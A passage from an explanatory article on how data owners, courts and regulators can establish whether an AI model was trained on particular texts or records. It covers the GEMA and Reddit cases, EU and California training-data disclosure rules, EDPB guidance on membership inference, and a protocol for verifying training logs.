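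The court noted that researchers can examine perplexity and entropy to tell whether a model has memorised a text. These methods come closest to a membership test, but the court did not need to apply them. A repetitive chorus would also have been a bad test case, since such text tends to have low perplexity whether or not the model has memorised it.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, to pay damages, and to disclose how much it had used them and what it had earned. An appeal is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

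GEMA has since won a second case in Munich, over six songs. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reported in July that Suno, which generates music, must pay damages. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court heard research on extracting training data and found that the model had memorised the songs. The court also found that Suno had taken them from YouTube by getting around download restrictions, which no test of the model could have established.

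### Access without training

Reddit, the discussion site, sued the search company Perplexity and three other companies in October 2025 over the collection of its posts. To gather evidence, Reddit had published a test post that, according to its complaint, only Google's search crawler could reach. Within hours, Perplexity's service could reproduce the post's contents.

The post worked much like a canary, because it contained material that existed nowhere else. If Reddit's account is right, it is strong evidence that Perplexity obtained the post through Google's search results. It is not evidence of training, because Perplexity's service looks up web pages when a user asks a question and passes them to a language model, so it can quote a page the model never trained on. A few hours would also be very little time to train and release a new model.

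A hospital could make the same mistake if a vendor's assistant quotes a patient's note, because the assistant may have fetched the note from a database that the hospital connected to it. To test for training, the auditor has to disable search and database access, as GEMA's lawyers did with web search, or use a model without either. The rank test for canaries would then give a p-value. Evidence of access can still matter, because fetching the note may itself break a contract or a privacy law.

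### Where a statistical test could help

Courts have managed without membership tests, though they have not rejected them. An owner who has the developer's download logs doesn't need statistical evidence. New lawsuits follow the same pattern. Publishers and authors suing the companies behind Grok allege that the companies pirated books for training, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*. Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says* reports that the owners of 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley accuse Anthropic of training on the lyrics and enabling its chatbot to produce infringing text.

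A test would matter more if a developer denied using the data and the developer's files were missing or could not be obtained. It could also help earlier, when an owner has to give a court enough reason to order the developer to produce its files. A mark drawn at random and deposited before release would suit this purpose. Once produced, the files could show which records the developer used and where it got them.

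Extraction is a poor way to choose which works to sue over at this stage. Cooper and colleagues argue that memorisation varies so much between works, even those by the same author, that it is hard to handle in a class action, where the members must share common issues. A publisher that sued only over extractable books would leave out most of the books a developer had used.

### Public summaries of training data

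Data owners would need fewer tests if developers had to disclose what they trained on. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The Act set August 2026 as the start of the Commission's power to enforce these duties.

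In the template, the developer must name the large public datasets it used, describe licensed and other private data in general terms, and list the main websites it scraped. The list must cover the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, with a lower requirement for small companies. A newspaper might find its site on the list, but a blogger probably would not, because small sites can be left off even if the developer used them.

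Private medical notes would appear in a published summary at most as part of a broad category, and the hospital's vendor may not have to publish one. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on these duties only if it uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less.

California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, covers generative AI systems released since 2022, including those that a company has fine-tuned. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets that gives the sources or owners, the approximate number of records, and whether the data contain copyrighted material or personal information. xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block the law shortly before it took effect. The law applies to systems meant for the public. Its definition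 of the public excludes a hospital's medical staff, so it may not cover a tool that only doctors use.

Neither law requires developers to list individual works or records, and an outsider can't easily check whether a summary is complete. But a developer that publishes a summary is committed to that account of its data. If the hospital's mark later turned up in a model whose summary mentioned no medical records, the developer would have to explain the discrepancy.

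### Membership tests in data protection

Data-protection regulators can use membership inference to help judge whether a trained model contains personal data. Developers sometimes argue that privacy law does not apply to a model itself because it contains none. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed this argument in December 2024 in Opinion 28/2024. The Board advises regulators to accept the argument only if the chance of obtaining personal data from the model, whether by extraction or through ordinary queries, is insignificant. As evidence, regulators can consider how well the model resists known attacks, including membership inference and attempts to make it reproduce training data.

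This reverses the roles in an ordinary audit, since the developer now has to show that the tests fail. The developer can also randomly set aside comparable records before training, which removes the main obstacle to a sound test. But a good average result would not be enough, because it can hide the few highly exposed records that Aerni and colleagues warn about.

Passing such a test does not show that a developer used the data lawfully. The Board treats lawfulness as a separate question and notes that unlawful processing during development can affect whether later use of the model is lawful.

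### Proofs supplied by the developer

A developer could also prove what it trained on. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe a protocol for this:

1. Before training, the developer fixes the random seed in a way that it can't choose to its advantage.
2. During training, it saves copies of the model at regular intervals. It also records the data, their order and the settings, and commits to this record cryptographically so that it can't change the record later.
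3. A verifier receives the record, picks some intervals and repeats the training from one saved copy to the next. The results should match, apart from small differences caused by hardware.
4. The verifier also checks the loss on the listed data. A model fits examples it has just trained on unusually well for a short time, so data that the developer claims to have used in an interval should show this effect at its end.

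The last step is a membership test, which the verifier can run under far better conditions than an outsider because it can test the model just after the model processed the data. This test helps catch a developer that lists data it never used. Repeating the training helps catch data the developer left out, but only in the intervals the verifier repeats. If the verifier picks 10 of 1,000 intervals at random and the developer hid records in one, the check has a 99% chance of missing them.

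The developer has to commit to its log during training, so the protocol also makes it harder to construct a false log afterwards, as Kong and colleagues did. The verifier would still need access to confidential data and enough computing power to repeat parts of the training.

No court in the cases above had such a proof to examine. A hospital could ask for one in its contract before it shares any records, and name an independent verifier. It can't get one later from a vendor that kept no record of how it trained its model.
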